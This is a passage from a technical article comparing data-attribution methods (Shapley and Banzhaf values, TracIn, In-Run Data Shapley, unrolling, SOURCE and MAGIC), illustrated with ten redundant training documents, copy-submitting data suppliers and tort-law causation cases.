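If either of two documents, A and B, is enough to produce a behaviour, the utility function v is the piece for A plus the piece for B minus the piece for the pair. Without the subtraction, v would be 2 rather than 1 when both are present. A gets 1 from its own piece and loses 1/2 as its share of the pair's piece, so it scores 1/2, as does B. Retraining can show that either document is enough, but it can't show that they should split the pair's piece equally, because the equal split follows from symmetry and efficiency.

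The Banzhaf value is also the only value that satisfies a particular set of axioms. *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) lists them as null player, symmetry, linearity and "2-efficiency", which requires that if two sources merge, the merged source scores the sum of their separate scores. Suppose someone joins two of the ten harmful documents into a single file that still counts as two towards the threshold. The file's Banzhaf value is 36/256, twice the 36/512 that each document had separately. Its Shapley value is 2/9, or about 0.22, slightly more than the two documents' combined 0.20. Shapley scores can therefore depend on how the text is divided into documents.

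### Different situations with the same scores

The ten documents would still have Shapley values of 0.1 each if one document were enough, if all ten were necessary, or if each added a tenth of the behaviour (dilution). The documents are interchangeable in all these cases, so the axioms require their scores to be equal and sum to 1. But to end the behaviour completely, someone would have to remove eight documents if any three are enough, and only one if all ten are necessary.

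Banzhaf values distinguish some of these cases but not others. If the behaviour requires eight of the ten documents instead of three, a document matters when exactly seven of the other nine are present. There are again 36 such combinations, so the score is still 36/512. But removing three documents would now be enough to end the behaviour, whereas before it took eight.

*Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* gives a general explanation for this. A utility function over n examples assigns a number to each of the 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty subsets, and the Shapley calculation reduces those numbers to n scores. With ten documents, it reduces 1,023 numbers to 10. Many different utility functions must therefore produce the same scores, so the scores alone cannot identify which function produced them.

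The paper calls a utility function "Shapley-informative" if the sum of a subset's scores usually indicates how well a model trained on that subset would do. Accuracy over a whole test often fails this condition. Two examples that help with different questions may have the same scores as two copies that help with the same question, and the sum doesn't distinguish between these pairs. Choosing the examples with the highest scores can therefore fill a selection with duplicates.

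Correctness on one test question is easier to recover, provided that no training example helps in some cases and hurts in others. The ten documents meet this condition. A subset's Shapley values sum to 0.3 or more exactly when it produces the behaviour. An investigator would still need further retraining to find the 0.3 cutoff, because it cannot be worked out from the individual scores.

The paper's selection method, NASH, therefore keeps separate scores for simple components of the test, such as single questions. For each component, it adds up the scores of the examples in a subset and applies a function that flattens out as the sum grows, so further examples that help with the same questions count for less. This is a sensible way to avoid choosing duplicates, but it would not by itself show an auditor how many documents to remove, because the flattening function is part of the selection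 method and does not measure redundancy in the data.

### Paying for copies

Suppose suppliers A and B hold the same document, which is enough by itself to produce some useful behaviour. B submits it once and A submits k copies. Each of the k + 1 documents then has a Shapley value of 1/(k + 1), so A's total is k/(k + 1).

For the Banzhaf value, a document matters only if all k others are absent. Each therefore scores 1/2ᵏ, and A's total is k/2ᵏ.

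| Copies submitted by A | A's Shapley total | A's Banzhaf total | B's Banzhaf value | A's share of all Banzhaf scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 3/4 |
| 10 | 10/11 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 10/11 |

Under the Shapley value, A can take most of the payment without contributing anything new. Any other rule that satisfies symmetry and efficiency gives the same result, because the copies are interchangeable with B's document and the scores must sum to 1. A rule that avoids rewarding copies must give up one of these axioms or score something other than documents.

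The Banzhaf value does not satisfy efficiency, so A gains nothing from a second copy and loses from a third. But this protection works only if the buyer pays the raw scores. If the buyer instead divides a fixed budget in proportion to the scores, A again receives k/(k + 1), as the last column shows. Under either rule, A's copies also reduce B's payment, although B's document hasn't changed.

Scoring the suppliers instead of the documents solves the problem. Each of the two suppliers is sufficient, so both get 1/2 under either rule, however many copies A submits. But the buyer must know which supplier each document came from, and Han and colleagues point out that a supplier can act under several false identities. It may also be unclear whether two websites that carry the same text count as one supplier or two.

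If the document is harmful and the scores assign blame, B has an incentive to get other people to republish the page, because that would reduce B's score.

### When copying pays

Han and colleagues prove a general version of this result under two conditions. The utility function must be submodular, which means that a source never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set contained in it. Copies must also be fully redundant, adding nothing to a set that already contains the original or another copy. Under these conditions:

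- A supplier's Shapley total never falls as the supplier adds copies, and it approaches the value that the supplier's data would have alone.
- The Banzhaf total stays the same after one extra copy, never rises after that, and approaches zero.
- The leave-one-out total falls to zero after one extra copy.

The difference comes from how much weight each rule gives to small sets. In one of their examples with three suppliers, the first supplier's data add 3 to the value of an empty training set, 2 on average to that of one other supplier's data, and 1 to that of both others' data combined. The Shapley value weights these gains equally, so the supplier gets 2. If the supplier submits a second copy, the combined weights for the two copies become 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The supplier's Shapley total rises to 7/3, while its Banzhaf total stays at 2. The Shapley total rises because it averages over random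 orders of adding the data, and one of two copies is more likely than a single copy to come early, when it adds more.

Suppliers could try to evade copy detection by altering each copy slightly. Han and colleagues show that this gains them little as long as the altered copies remain almost redundant. They also construct a "Robust Shapley value", which gives less weight to small sets, resists copying, and satisfies every Shapley axiom except efficiency.

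The two suppliers with a sufficient document meet both conditions of the theorem, but a three-document threshold meets neither. The first harmful document adds nothing and the third adds everything, so contributions can grow as the set grows. Copies can also matter if each one counts towards the threshold. Suppose there are exactly three harmful documents, one from supplier A. A's Banzhaf value is 1/4. If A submits a second copy, there are four documents worth 3/8 each, and A's total triples to 3/4. With a third copy it reaches 9/8. Copying raises A's Shapley total less, from 1/3 to 1/2 to 3/5.

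In practice, copies often do add something, as Shilov and colleagues showed with planted passages. The theorem therefore applies best to behaviours that a model learns fully from one exposure, and its guarantee does not extend to behaviours that need repetition.

### Giving priority to whoever came first

Zheng, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley*, keep efficiency and give up symmetry instead. They consider a company that packages other people's data for sale. If the company adds a copy of the entire dataset, symmetry gives the copy half of the total value, although the company has contributed no new information.

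Their method sorts the data into ordered classes, such as originals first and modified versions second. It then averages contributions only over orders that follow this ranking, so every original arrives before any modified version. A class's total score is the improvement it brings once all earlier classes are present. An exact duplicate of the dataset gets 0, while a modified version that improves the model gets credit for doing so. In the two-supplier example, if B published the document first, B gets 1 and all of A's copies get 0.

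Putting originals in the first class and their rewrites in the second works well when the originals alone are enough to produce the behaviour, but it can go wrong when they are not. Suppose one harmful page has nine rewrites, and any three of the ten pages produce the behaviour. The original is added first and changes nothing by itself. The behaviour always appears when the second rewrite is added, and each rewrite is equally likely to be second. Each rewrite therefore scores 1/9 and the original scores 0, even though the rewrites would not exist without it.

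The axiom that replaces symmetry leads to a similar result whenever sources from different classes are useless without each other. The source in the earlier class scores 0, and the one in the later class gets all the credit. This rule may be acceptable for paying someone who improves an existing dataset, but it is a poor way to trace where an idea came from.

The method also requires knowing which example came first. A company usually knows which images it made by editing others, but finding out which of a thousand similar web pages is the original can be difficult or impossible.

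### An experiment with near-duplicates

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, measured how near-duplicates affect such scores in GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. Their dataset of questions and answers had 1,000 unique records and 100 groups of five near-duplicates. Each group had one question with its true answer and four copies of that record, each with one random token of the answer replaced.

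They trained 1,000 copies of the model, including each record in each copy's training data with probability one half. To measure the influence of record i on the model's prediction of record t, they took the average loss on t of the copies trained without i and subtracted the average loss on t of the copies trained with i. A record's influence on the model's prediction of that same record is called self-influence.

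This procedure estimates a Banzhaf value. Since independent coin tosses decide which records go into each training set, every combination of the other records is equally likely, whether or not record i is present. The expected difference between the two averages is therefore

(1/2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where v is minus the loss on record t. Each record is present in about 500 of the models and absent from the other 500, so the same 1,000 models provide estimates for all 1,500 records at once.

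| Average over records | Unique records | Records with near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Self-influence | 1.410 | 0.495 |
| Overlap between generated and true answer (BLEU, at most 1) | 0.070 | 0.363 |
| Largest influence divided by second largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |

The models reproduced answers that had near-duplicates about five times as well as the other answers on the overlap measure, yet the records with near-duplicates had only about a third of the self-influence. Someone who used self-influence to find private records that a model might reveal would therefore rank the more exposed records as safer. The fivefold difference is an average, and the overlap varied widely among the near-duplicated records.

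Self-influence drops less than it would if the five versions were perfectly redundant. If any one version had the same effect as all five, a record would matter only when the other four were absent, which happens in one-sixteenth of cases. Its self-influence would then be about 0.09 instead of 0.495. The versions evidently substitute for each other only in part, which is unsurprising because each altered answer contains a wrong token and repetition can strengthen what a model has learned.

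Meeus and colleagues suggest looking at how influence is distributed over all the records, because a small gap between the largest influence and the next one can reveal near-duplicates. They tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, using 1,000 image classifiers. Among photographs with above-median self-influence, the one with the smallest gap had a self-influence of 0.6680, and a near-duplicate influenced it by 0.6681. The five photographs with the next smallest gaps also had near-duplicates.

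This is a useful warning sign, but it does not establish redundancy, because the ten documents would also have equal scores under dilution.

The Banzhaf interpretation also depends on each example being included with probability one half. In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) used the same kind of comparison but trained each model on a random quarter of about two million documents. In the case of the ten harmful documents, if each of the other nine is present with probability 1/4, the chance that exactly two are present is 0.30, compared with 0.07 at probability 1/2 and about three in a million at 9/10. An auditor who reports such a score should therefore also report what fraction of the data each model was trained on.

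Zhang and colleagues wanted a measure that excludes what many documents share. Their measure, which they call counterfactual memorization, is a document's influence on how accurately the model predicts that document's own tokens (its self-influence). Among roughly 38,000 news articles with near-duplicates, the score tended to fall as the number of near-duplicates rose, with a correlation of −0.39. This suited their purpose, because they were looking for information that a model could have learned from only one place. But an investigator trying to explain a behaviour that the model could have learned from many pages may overlook those pages, because they tend to score low.

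### As the number of owners grows

More data usually means smaller scores. Ghorbani, Kim and Zou (2020), in *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation*, noted that the size of a single example's Shapley value typically falls in inverse proportion to the size of the dataset. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, give a more precise result for a data owner whose dataset stays the same while more and more owners join. With I owners in total, the Shapley value of owner i is approximately

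(nᵢ/n̄) × cᵢ × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(I − 1))/I.

Here nᵢ is the size of the owner's dataset and n̄ is the average size. The number cᵢ measures how the owner's data differ from everyone else's, counting only differences that affect the model's performance. The sum of fractions grows like log I, so the value shrinks roughly as (log I)/I.

The logarithm comes from small groups of owners. When an owner joins k others, the mixture of data changes by an amount roughly proportional to 1/k, and the Shapley value averages this change over every possible k. The leave-one-out effect is measured only on the largest group, so it shrinks roughly as 1/I. Going from 100 owners to 10,000 therefore divides the leave-one-out effect by about 100, but divides the leading term of the Shapley value by only about 53.

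If an owner's data have the same average features as everyone else's, cᵢ is 0, so the leading term vanishes and the remainder is at most of order 1/I. The leading term is negative if the data move the mixture in an unhelpful direction. This term therefore measures how distinctive a dataset is rather than its share of everything the model learned.

The theorem assumes that performance depends smoothly on the proportions of different kinds of data, and that the other data owners are drawn independently from one population. A harmful behaviour that appears only after three documents violates the smoothness assumption, so the theorem is better suited to a large data market than to this kind of threshold.

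### Is a fair share a causal share?

Efficiency makes sense for a payoff because all the money has to go to someone, but an explanation of a model's behaviour has no such sum to divide. Under the axioms, each of the ten documents gets 0.1, so together they receive full credit for the behaviour even though removing any one of them would not change it. One might object that these shares look like a causal finding but are not one.

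The best defence of the Shapley value comes from tort law, which has to divide compensation for harm among several wrongdoers. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, describe three people who lean on a parked car at once and send it over a cliff. Any two would have been enough, so none of the three is a but-for cause. Ferey and Dehez argue that the but-for test is too restrictive because it counts only what each person adds when the other two are already leaning on the car. The Shapley value also counts what each adds when only one other person is leaning on it, and it assigns each of them a third of the damages.

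The Shapley value can also give unequal shares. In another example, a pond becomes lethal to fish above 75 units of poison. One firm pours in 50 units and two others pour in 30 each. The but-for test holds only the first firm liable, because it is the only firm whose absence alone would have saved the fish. The Shapley value assigns two-thirds of the damages to the first firm and one-sixth to each of the others. The others get a share because the first firm's poison would not have been lethal without at least one of them.

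Ferey and Dehez also give each axiom a legal meaning. Efficiency ensures that the victim receives full compensation and no more. The null player axiom means that people who contributed nothing pay nothing, and symmetry means that equal contributors pay the same amount. Additivity, a simple form of linearity, means that payments are the same whether two separate harms are settled together or one at a time.

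Part of this defence does carry over to training data. Suppose that adding documents can switch a behaviour on but never off. A document's Shapley and Banzhaf values are then positive exactly when it belongs to some minimal sufficient set, which makes it a cause under the NESS test. An exact score of zero therefore means that the document never makes a difference, whichever other documents are included. If some documents can also suppress the behaviour, positive and negative contributions may cancel, and a score of zero no longer shows this.

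The size of the score, however, depends heavily on which rule is used. Ferey and Dehez describe a case where lung cancer requires 100 units of asbestos and 21 defendants each supplied 5, so any 20 of them would have been enough. The Shapley value gives each defendant 1/21, or about 0.05, while the Banzhaf value is only about 0.00002. Both rules count all the defendants as causes, but their scores differ by a factor of about 2,500, and no further fact about asbestos could settle which is correct.

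Lawyers have reason to prefer the larger number because the victim needs compensation. *How to Share Joint Liability* (Dehez and Ferey, 2013) describes its analysis as normative and looks for divisions of the damages to which no group of wrongdoers could object. A companion article, *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016), uses weights to represent a two-step legal process that considers causation first and responsibility second. These are good arguments for using Shapley values to pay data suppliers or divide liability, but they don't show that a document with a score of 0.1 did a tenth of the causing.

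### Counting the ways to be a cause

Braham and van Hees (2009), in *Degrees of Causation*, defend a more directly causal interpretation. They accept that an action either is or is not a cause on a specific occasion. But an action can be necessary to more or fewer of the sufficient sets that actually occurred, and they argue that counting these sets measures its overall contribution. Dividing each action's count by the total for all actions gives a normalised Banzhaf value. Each of the ten documents is necessary to 36 sufficient sets, so its value is 36/360, or 0.1, the same as its Shapley value.

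They explain why they don't count only minimal sufficient sets. Suppose all five members of a committee vote for a proposal, which passes if the first member votes for it or if at least three of the other four do. The first member belongs to one minimal sufficient set, while each of the others belongs to three, so counting only these sets would give the first member 1/13 and the others 3/13 each. That is implausible, because the first member's vote was enough by itself. Counting every sufficient set to which a vote was necessary gives the first member 11/23 and the others 3/23 each.

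Braham and van Hees reject the Shapley value because it assumes additivity, which they see no reason to require when explaining a single event. Combining two situations can create a different causal structure, so the shares in the combination need not equal the sum of the original shares. Their objection is weaker for a test score that is a sum over questions, but it applies to behaviours that depend on several conditions at once.

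Their treatment of repeated actions also shows that a causal share can differ from a fair payment. Suppose three firms each dump enough toxin to kill all the fish in a river. If one firm takes over another's business and dumps two of the three toxins, Braham and van Hees assign it two-thirds of the causal contribution, because it performed two of the three sufficient acts. By the same reasoning, a supplier who submits k copies of a sufficient document has a causal share of k/(k + 1), even though that result looked like cheating in a data market.

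This account has two weaknesses when applied to training data. First, Braham and van Hees require the shares to sum to 1 so that they can compare people, and this stipulation brings back the main effect of efficiency. Second, it is unclear why the number of sufficient sets should measure the strength of a cause. The ten documents contain many overlapping sufficient sets, but there was only one training run, and the count does not measure how much each document changed the model during that run.

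Causal shares also don't settle who is to blame. Braham and van Hees describe a subordinate officer who orders the execution of a prisoner while a senior officer, who could have overruled the order, stays silent. Their measure gives the two equal shares, but they consider the senior officer clearly more responsible because of that authority. Similarly, one author may have planted a harmful page while another published a similar page as a warning, but a score based on v(S) cannot reflect this difference.

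Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, reject the idea that causation comes in degrees. They argue that we can explain talk of larger and smaller contributions by referring to other things that do come in degrees, and that no single quantity could play every role such talk requires. The ten documents support their view. Each has a leave-one-out effect of 0, a Banzhaf value of 0.07, a Shapley value of 0.1 and a degree of responsibility of 1/8, even though we know the effect of removing any combination of them. More retraining would not reveal which of these is the true amount of causation, because the measures count different things.

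## Methods that follow the training run step by step

The scores described so far compare the results of training on different sets of documents, so they can't show which documents changed the model in the actual run. TracIn and In-Run Data Shapley use the record of that run to divide the improvement at each step among the examples used in that step. Given ten identical examples, they can assign 75% of the credit to the first and almost none to the tenth. Unrolling methods use the same record to estimate what would have happened without a given example. By that estimate, removing any one of the ten would hardly have changed the result.

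### Crediting each step to its example

Training usually proceeds by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the parameters in many small steps, each based on a few examples. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, start from an idealised version with one example per step. They measure the model's loss on a test example z′ before and after each step. The credit of a training example z is the total fall in that loss over the steps that use z:

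TracIn(z, z′) = Σ [ℓ(θₜ, z′) − ℓ(θₜ₊₁, z′)].

Here θₜ are the parameters before step t. Each step belongs to exactly one example, so the credits of all the examples add up to the total fall in loss during training. The ideal method therefore has the efficiency property without any retraining.

This example reuses the one-parameter model and its ten identical examples, without the ridge penalty. The output θ starts at 0, the correct answer is 1, and the model trains once on each example. The loss is half the squared error, so with a step size of 0.5, each step halves the remaining error. The test example is another copy of the training example.

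| Step | Loss before | Loss after | Credit | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 75% |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.031 | 0.094 | 19% |
| 3 | 0.031 | 0.008 | 0.023 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.0000019 | 0.0000005 | 0.0000014 | 0.0003% |

The first example is credited with four times as much as the second, although they differ only in position. Further passes over the data would not close the gap, because the first pass leaves almost no error.

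Averaging over all possible orders gives every copy the same credit, because each is equally likely to come first. That credit is 0.05, a tenth of the total, which in this example is also each copy's Shapley value. Economic forecasters' results also depend on the order when they explain the gap between two forecasts by replacing the old inputs one at a time. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) notes that such a calculation is exact for the chosen order but can change materially with another.

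Some orders are unrealistic, since developers fine-tune a model after pretraining it. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) proposes averaging only over orders that respect such constraints. But any average over orders describes a set of possible runs rather than the single run in question.

### Gradients and checkpoints

The ideal method is impractical because someone has to choose the test example before training starts. It also can't handle batches, since there is no obvious way to split one fall in loss between the examples that produced it together. Pruthi and colleagues therefore approximate the credit at each step by

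η ∇ℓ(θₜ, z′) · ∇ℓ(θₜ, z),

where η is the step size. The product is large when training on z moves the parameters in a direction that also lowers the loss on z′. For a batch, each member gets its own product, divided by the batch size.

For the ten copies, the approximate credits are 0.5, 0.125, 0.031 and so on. They sum to 0.667, a third more than the real fall, because the straight-line approximation overestimates the effect of steps this large. Real training usually takes smaller steps. In a network trained on handwritten digits, Pruthi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the approximate and actual changes in loss at each step.

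The practical version, TracInCP, uses only a few saved copies of the model, called checkpoints. It calculates the gradient product for every training example at each checkpoint, as if the model had trained on all of them at that point. Identical examples therefore get identical scores. Pruthi and colleagues suggest that this in a sense improves on the ideal definition, because the order of the data would change in another run.

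However, the scores no longer reliably add up to the fall in loss, which was 0.5 in this example. With a single checkpoint at the start of the ten steps, the ten scores sum to 5. With one at the end, they sum to about 0.000005, because the gradients have almost vanished by then. Pruthi and colleagues recommend choosing checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily, which avoids the largest errors, but TracInCP still measures gradient similarity at selected moments, not what each example contributed during training.

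Their main test was finding mislabelled images. They gave 10% of the images in CIFAR-10 wrong labels and ranked every image by its estimated influence on its own loss. The first 20% of the ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, compared with less than 50% for influence functions. The result is useful, but a mislabelled image is an outlier with few substitutes, so the test provides little evidence about redundant data.

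### Which example did the work

Pruthi and colleagues argue that deletion is the wrong test when a training set contains copies, and ideal TracIn avoids giving every copy a score near zero. It is closer to measuring what Hall calls production than what he calls dependence. In this run, the first copy produced most of the reduction in loss on the test example, much as Suzy's rock broke the bottle, and the later copies reduced the loss only a little further.

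The credits don't show what would have happened without the first copy. If we remove it, the second copy provides most of the same reduction in loss, and the nine remaining steps still bring the loss down to 0.000002. Removing any one copy raises the final loss by only 0.0000014, which equals the credit of the tenth copy, which had no later copies to replace it.

An auditor would want the record of the run when asking which data actually produced a behaviour. Suppose two vendors supplied similar harmful pages, and the behaviour appeared while the model was training on the first vendor's pages. The second vendor's pages came later and changed almost nothing. If the first vendor claims that its data had no effect because the second vendor's would have been enough, step-by-step credits are good evidence against that claim. They would be a poor guide to preventing the behaviour, because without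 the first vendor's pages the model would have learned it from the second's. They are also a poor basis for payment if the developer shuffled the data, since most of the money would go to whichever pages happened to come first.

The credits can mislead even as a history of training. Suppose one page lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.125, unrelated training erases what the model learned and raises the loss back to 0.5, and a second page lowers it to 0.125 again. Both pages get a credit of 0.375, although the finished model may retain nothing from the first. The credits still add up to the total drop in loss, because the unrelated training gets −0.375.

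The credits also depend on how one measures the harmful behaviour. The outputs after the first three copies are 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. If one measures the behaviour as on when the output is at least 0.8 and off otherwise, the third copy gets all the credit, even though the first two moved the output most of the way to that threshold.

### A Shapley game at every step

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* offers a more principled way to divide the credit within a batch. It treats each training step as a separate game, in which the players are the examples in that step's batch. For a subset S of the batch, define

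vₜ(S) = ℓ(θₜ) − ℓ(θₜ − η Σᵢ gᵢ),

where the sum runs over the examples in S, gᵢ is the gradient of example i's loss, and ℓ is the test loss. So vₜ(S) is the fall in loss if that one step had used only S. In-Run Data Shapley calculates each example's Shapley value in this game and adds up the values over all the steps.

The exact values satisfy all four axioms for each step's game. By linearity, summing each example's values over the steps gives its Shapley value in the summed game, and by efficiency these sums add up to the total fall in loss. Symmetry guarantees equal scores for identical examples only when they are in the same batch, because an example can affect only the games of the steps that use it. With one example per step, each of the ten copies gets the same score as under ideal TracIn, including 75% for the first.

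Calculating exact values would require testing every subset of every batch, so the paper approximates the fall in loss. The first-order version treats it as a straight line:

vₜ(S) ≈ η Σᵢ g′ · gᵢ,

where g′ is the gradient of the test loss. Each example now adds the same amount whichever others are present. There is no interaction for the Shapley value to average over, and the score is the same gradient product as in TracIn.

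The second-order version subtracts

(η²/2) gᵢᵀH′ Σⱼ gⱼ

from example i's score, where H′ is the Hessian of the test loss and the sum covers the whole batch. This term accounts for overlap. Suppose all ten copies are in one batch and the step size is 0.05, so that together they halve the error. The first-order scores are 0.05 each and sum to 0.5, but the loss falls by only 0.375. The second-order scores are 0.0375 each, which gives the correct total. A copy that had the batch to itself would score 0.049.

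According to the paper, an example's contribution decreases if the training set contains many similar copies. But the overlap term includes only copies in the same batch, and in a large shuffled corpus most copies will be in different batches. A copy in an earlier batch lowers the example's score indirectly, by leaving less error to correct, and a copy in a later batch doesn't lower it at all.

In tests on GPT-2, the error for a single step was generally below 10% for the first-order approximation and below 4% for the second-order one. The first-order version took barely longer than ordinary training, and the second-order version took about twice as long. After the researchers removed the texts with negative scores (about 16% of the corpus in the second-order version), a retrained model needed around 25% fewer steps to reach the same test loss. This shows that the scores can find bad data,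 which is a comparatively easy case. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* explains that Data Shapley is good at separating corrupted examples from good ones because corrupted examples are consistently bad.

Another experiment measured how highly the method ranked a Wikipedia article about a musician when the test text was a new story on a similar topic. Among about 320,000 training texts, the first-order version ranked the article about 146th and the second-order version about 142nd. Influence functions ranked it about 292nd, and a word-matching method about 20,900th. The researchers conclude that owners of such texts may deserve royalties even when the output doesn't resemble their work. The result shows that influence can extend beyond shared wording, but more than a hundred other texts ranked higher, so it gives no reason to think the story depended on this article.

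### Why the game is not retraining

Each step's game starts from the parameters that the full run had reached, which already reflect the examples the game supposedly leaves out. It is therefore misleading to describe the summed game, as the paper does, as the total change in loss if the run had used only a subset of the data.

In the ten-copy example, for the nine copies other than the first, the summed game gives a fall in loss of 0.125, the same as steps 2 to 10 achieved in the real run. That would leave the loss at 0.375, but actually training on nine copies lowers it to 0.000002. The gap arises because the game starts the second copy from θ = 0.5, a value the model reached only by training on the first copy. The second-order term doesn't correct this, since it accounts for overlap within a step but not for what later steps would have done differently.

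Only the Shapley value satisfies the four axioms, so the paper also argues that using it "eliminates the uncertainty and ambiguity" about which attribution framework to choose. But the theorem selects a scoring rule only after someone has chosen a game. The retraining game gives each of the ten copies a tenth of the credit, and the in-run game gives the first copy three-quarters. Both sets of scores are Shapley values and satisfy all four axioms, so the axioms are no basis for choosing between them. The paper itself recommends retraining for questions about the learning process in general and in-run scores for questions about one model.

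The uniqueness theorem is no reason to prefer the Shapley value to the Banzhaf value in the versions that people actually compute. When the examples in a batch don't interact, their Shapley values, Banzhaf values and leave-one-out effects are all the same. When they interact only in pairs, as in the second-order version, the Shapley and Banzhaf values are still the same, because both split each pair's interaction equally.

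In-Run Data Shapley is still useful for applications that need values for a specific training run, as *f-INE* (2025) notes. The better argument for the method is that it sensibly divides a real quantity, the fall in loss at each step.

### Following a change to the end of the run

*Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation* (2026) writes several of these methods as versions of one formula. The versions differ in how they weight each training step and how they account for its effect on later steps. Unrolling methods include this effect, while TracIn and In-Run Data Shapley leave it out.

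Suppose we remove an example from step s and leave every other step as it was. At first, the parameters differ from those of the real run by ηₛgₛ. Each later step then changes this difference, because the model computes its gradients at a slightly different place. To a first approximation, step k multiplies the difference by I − ηₖHₖ, where I is the identity matrix and Hₖ is the Hessian of that step's batch. The estimated difference at the end is

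[Πₖ (I − ηₖHₖ)] ηₛgₛ,

with the product running over all steps after s.

In the halving example, every factor is 1/2. Removing the first copy immediately lowers θ by 0.5, but each of the nine later steps halves the difference, leaving 1/1,024. Removing the tenth copy lowers θ by 1/1,024, with no later steps to shrink the difference. The estimated effect on θ is therefore the same for all ten copies, and it is exact. The table compares the methods in terms of the loss, in millionths.

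| Method | First copy | Tenth copy | Sum over ten copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal TracIn, in the order of the run | 375,000 | 1.4 | 500,000 |
| Ideal TracIn, averaged over all orders | 50,000 | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Retraining without one copy | 1.4 | 1.4 | 14 |
| Unrolling | 0.95 | 0.95 | 9.5 |

Removing all ten copies would raise the loss by 0.5. Unrolling therefore measures how much the model depends on each example, but for redundant examples these effects are still tiny and don't sum to the effect of removing them all.

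Copies don't always have equal effects. If a run has two steps, with step sizes of 0.5 and 0.25, skipping the first lowers the final θ by 0.375 and skipping the second lowers it by only 0.125. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, stress the contrast with influence functions, which use only the finished model and so must give copies the same score.

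Wang and colleagues also show algebraically how later data can replace earlier data. In their approximation, an example's effect is its own gradient step minus a correction for each later example, and the correction grows with the similarity of the two gradients. An early text about quantum computing therefore loses more influence when many similar texts follow than when few do. In one experiment, they trained GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles and used one of the training texts, about a military video game, as the test text. After one pass over the data, the most influential example was a different text, about the history of war. The identical text ranked first only after the second and third passes. The exact source may therefore not rank first even when the method works properly.

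### Averaging over runs with SOURCE

Exact unrolling needs the parameters at every step, which takes too much storage for large models. Bae, Lin and colleagues introduced SOURCE, which needs only a handful of checkpoints, in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling*. It divides the run into a few segments and assumes that the average gradient and Hessian stay constant within each one. Later segments erase most of an earlier change in directions where the Hessian is large, but the change survives in directions where the Hessian is small. With only one segment, the formula is close to a damped influence function.

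SOURCE estimates an example's average effect over random batches, so it can be used without knowing when the example appeared in training. This makes it suitable for studying what usually depends on an example, but not for determining which of two copies in the same segment produced the effect. It can distinguish between segments, such as pretraining and fine-tuning.

The assumption that gradients stay constant can be badly wrong. In the halving example, the gradient shrinks by a factor of 512 between the first step and the last. Treating the run as one segment gives an estimated effect of about 0.02 for each copy, which is twenty times too large. Bae and colleagues recommend using more segments when conditions change quickly, although this takes more computation.

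The SOURCE experiments retrained models on random halves of the data and checked how well each method predicted the results. With scores from a single training run, SOURCE did better than TracIn, influence functions and the other methods on every task. Its advantage was especially clear when training had stopped early or had several stages. However, if an example has ten copies, a random half leaves out all of them only about once in a thousand times, so this test rarely measures what happens when a whole redundant group is missing.

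### Exact derivatives with MAGIC

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates the exact derivative through the entire training run. It fixes the starting parameters, the data order and every other random choice, so that only the data can change the result. The method therefore estimates how this specific model would have turned out with different data. To save storage, it uses an algorithm from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) that keeps some intermediate states and repeats parts of training to recover the rest. Each test example takes about three to five times as much computation as training the model.

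The predictions can be very accurate. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1% of the training data, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for a fine-tuned language model with two billion parameters. Earlier methods reached about 0.25 for the image classifier and did no better than chance for the language model. The predictions became less accurate as they removed more of the data, up to 20%.

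But even an exact derivative can mispredict the effect of removing examples. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains that MAGIC uses a single derivative, taken at the full dataset, to predict the result for every possible subset. It predicts that removing all ten copies lowers θ by 10/1,024, or about 0.01, when the real drop is 0.999. Removing a random 1% of the examples would almost never expose this error, because the chance of removing all ten copies is about one in 10²⁰.

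MAGIC also requires small changes in the data to affect the result smoothly, and in ordinary training they often don't. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the resulting model as the starting point. The method then can't attribute anything to the data used in those early steps, which may include the copies that contributed most to the output.

Long runs cause further trouble. *MathaMAGICal* describes applying the method to a model with 86 million parameters over 30,518 training steps. As the calculation worked backwards through the run, the derivative grew by 0.4–0.5% per step, which compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰ over the full run. Of the resulting scores, 44.7% were too large for the computer to represent. Limiting the growth made every score finite, but the scores predicted the results of retraining little better than chance, with correlations of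 0.22 and 0.17 in two runs.

Over windows of 100 steps in a larger model, the correlations were between 0.86 and 0.99. These results are convincing for the effect of data within a short stretch of training. But the rankings of individual blocks of text did not carry over to runs with other random seeds (correlation below 0.09), although patterns across whole types of data did, so an auditor can't assume that a document with a high score in one run would have mattered in another.

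### Sources of error

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, compared unrolling estimates with the real effect of removing an example from one step and repeating the rest of the run. They attributed the errors to a mismatch between the formula and the actual training procedure, to the straight-line approximation, and, to a small extent, to rounding and hardware.

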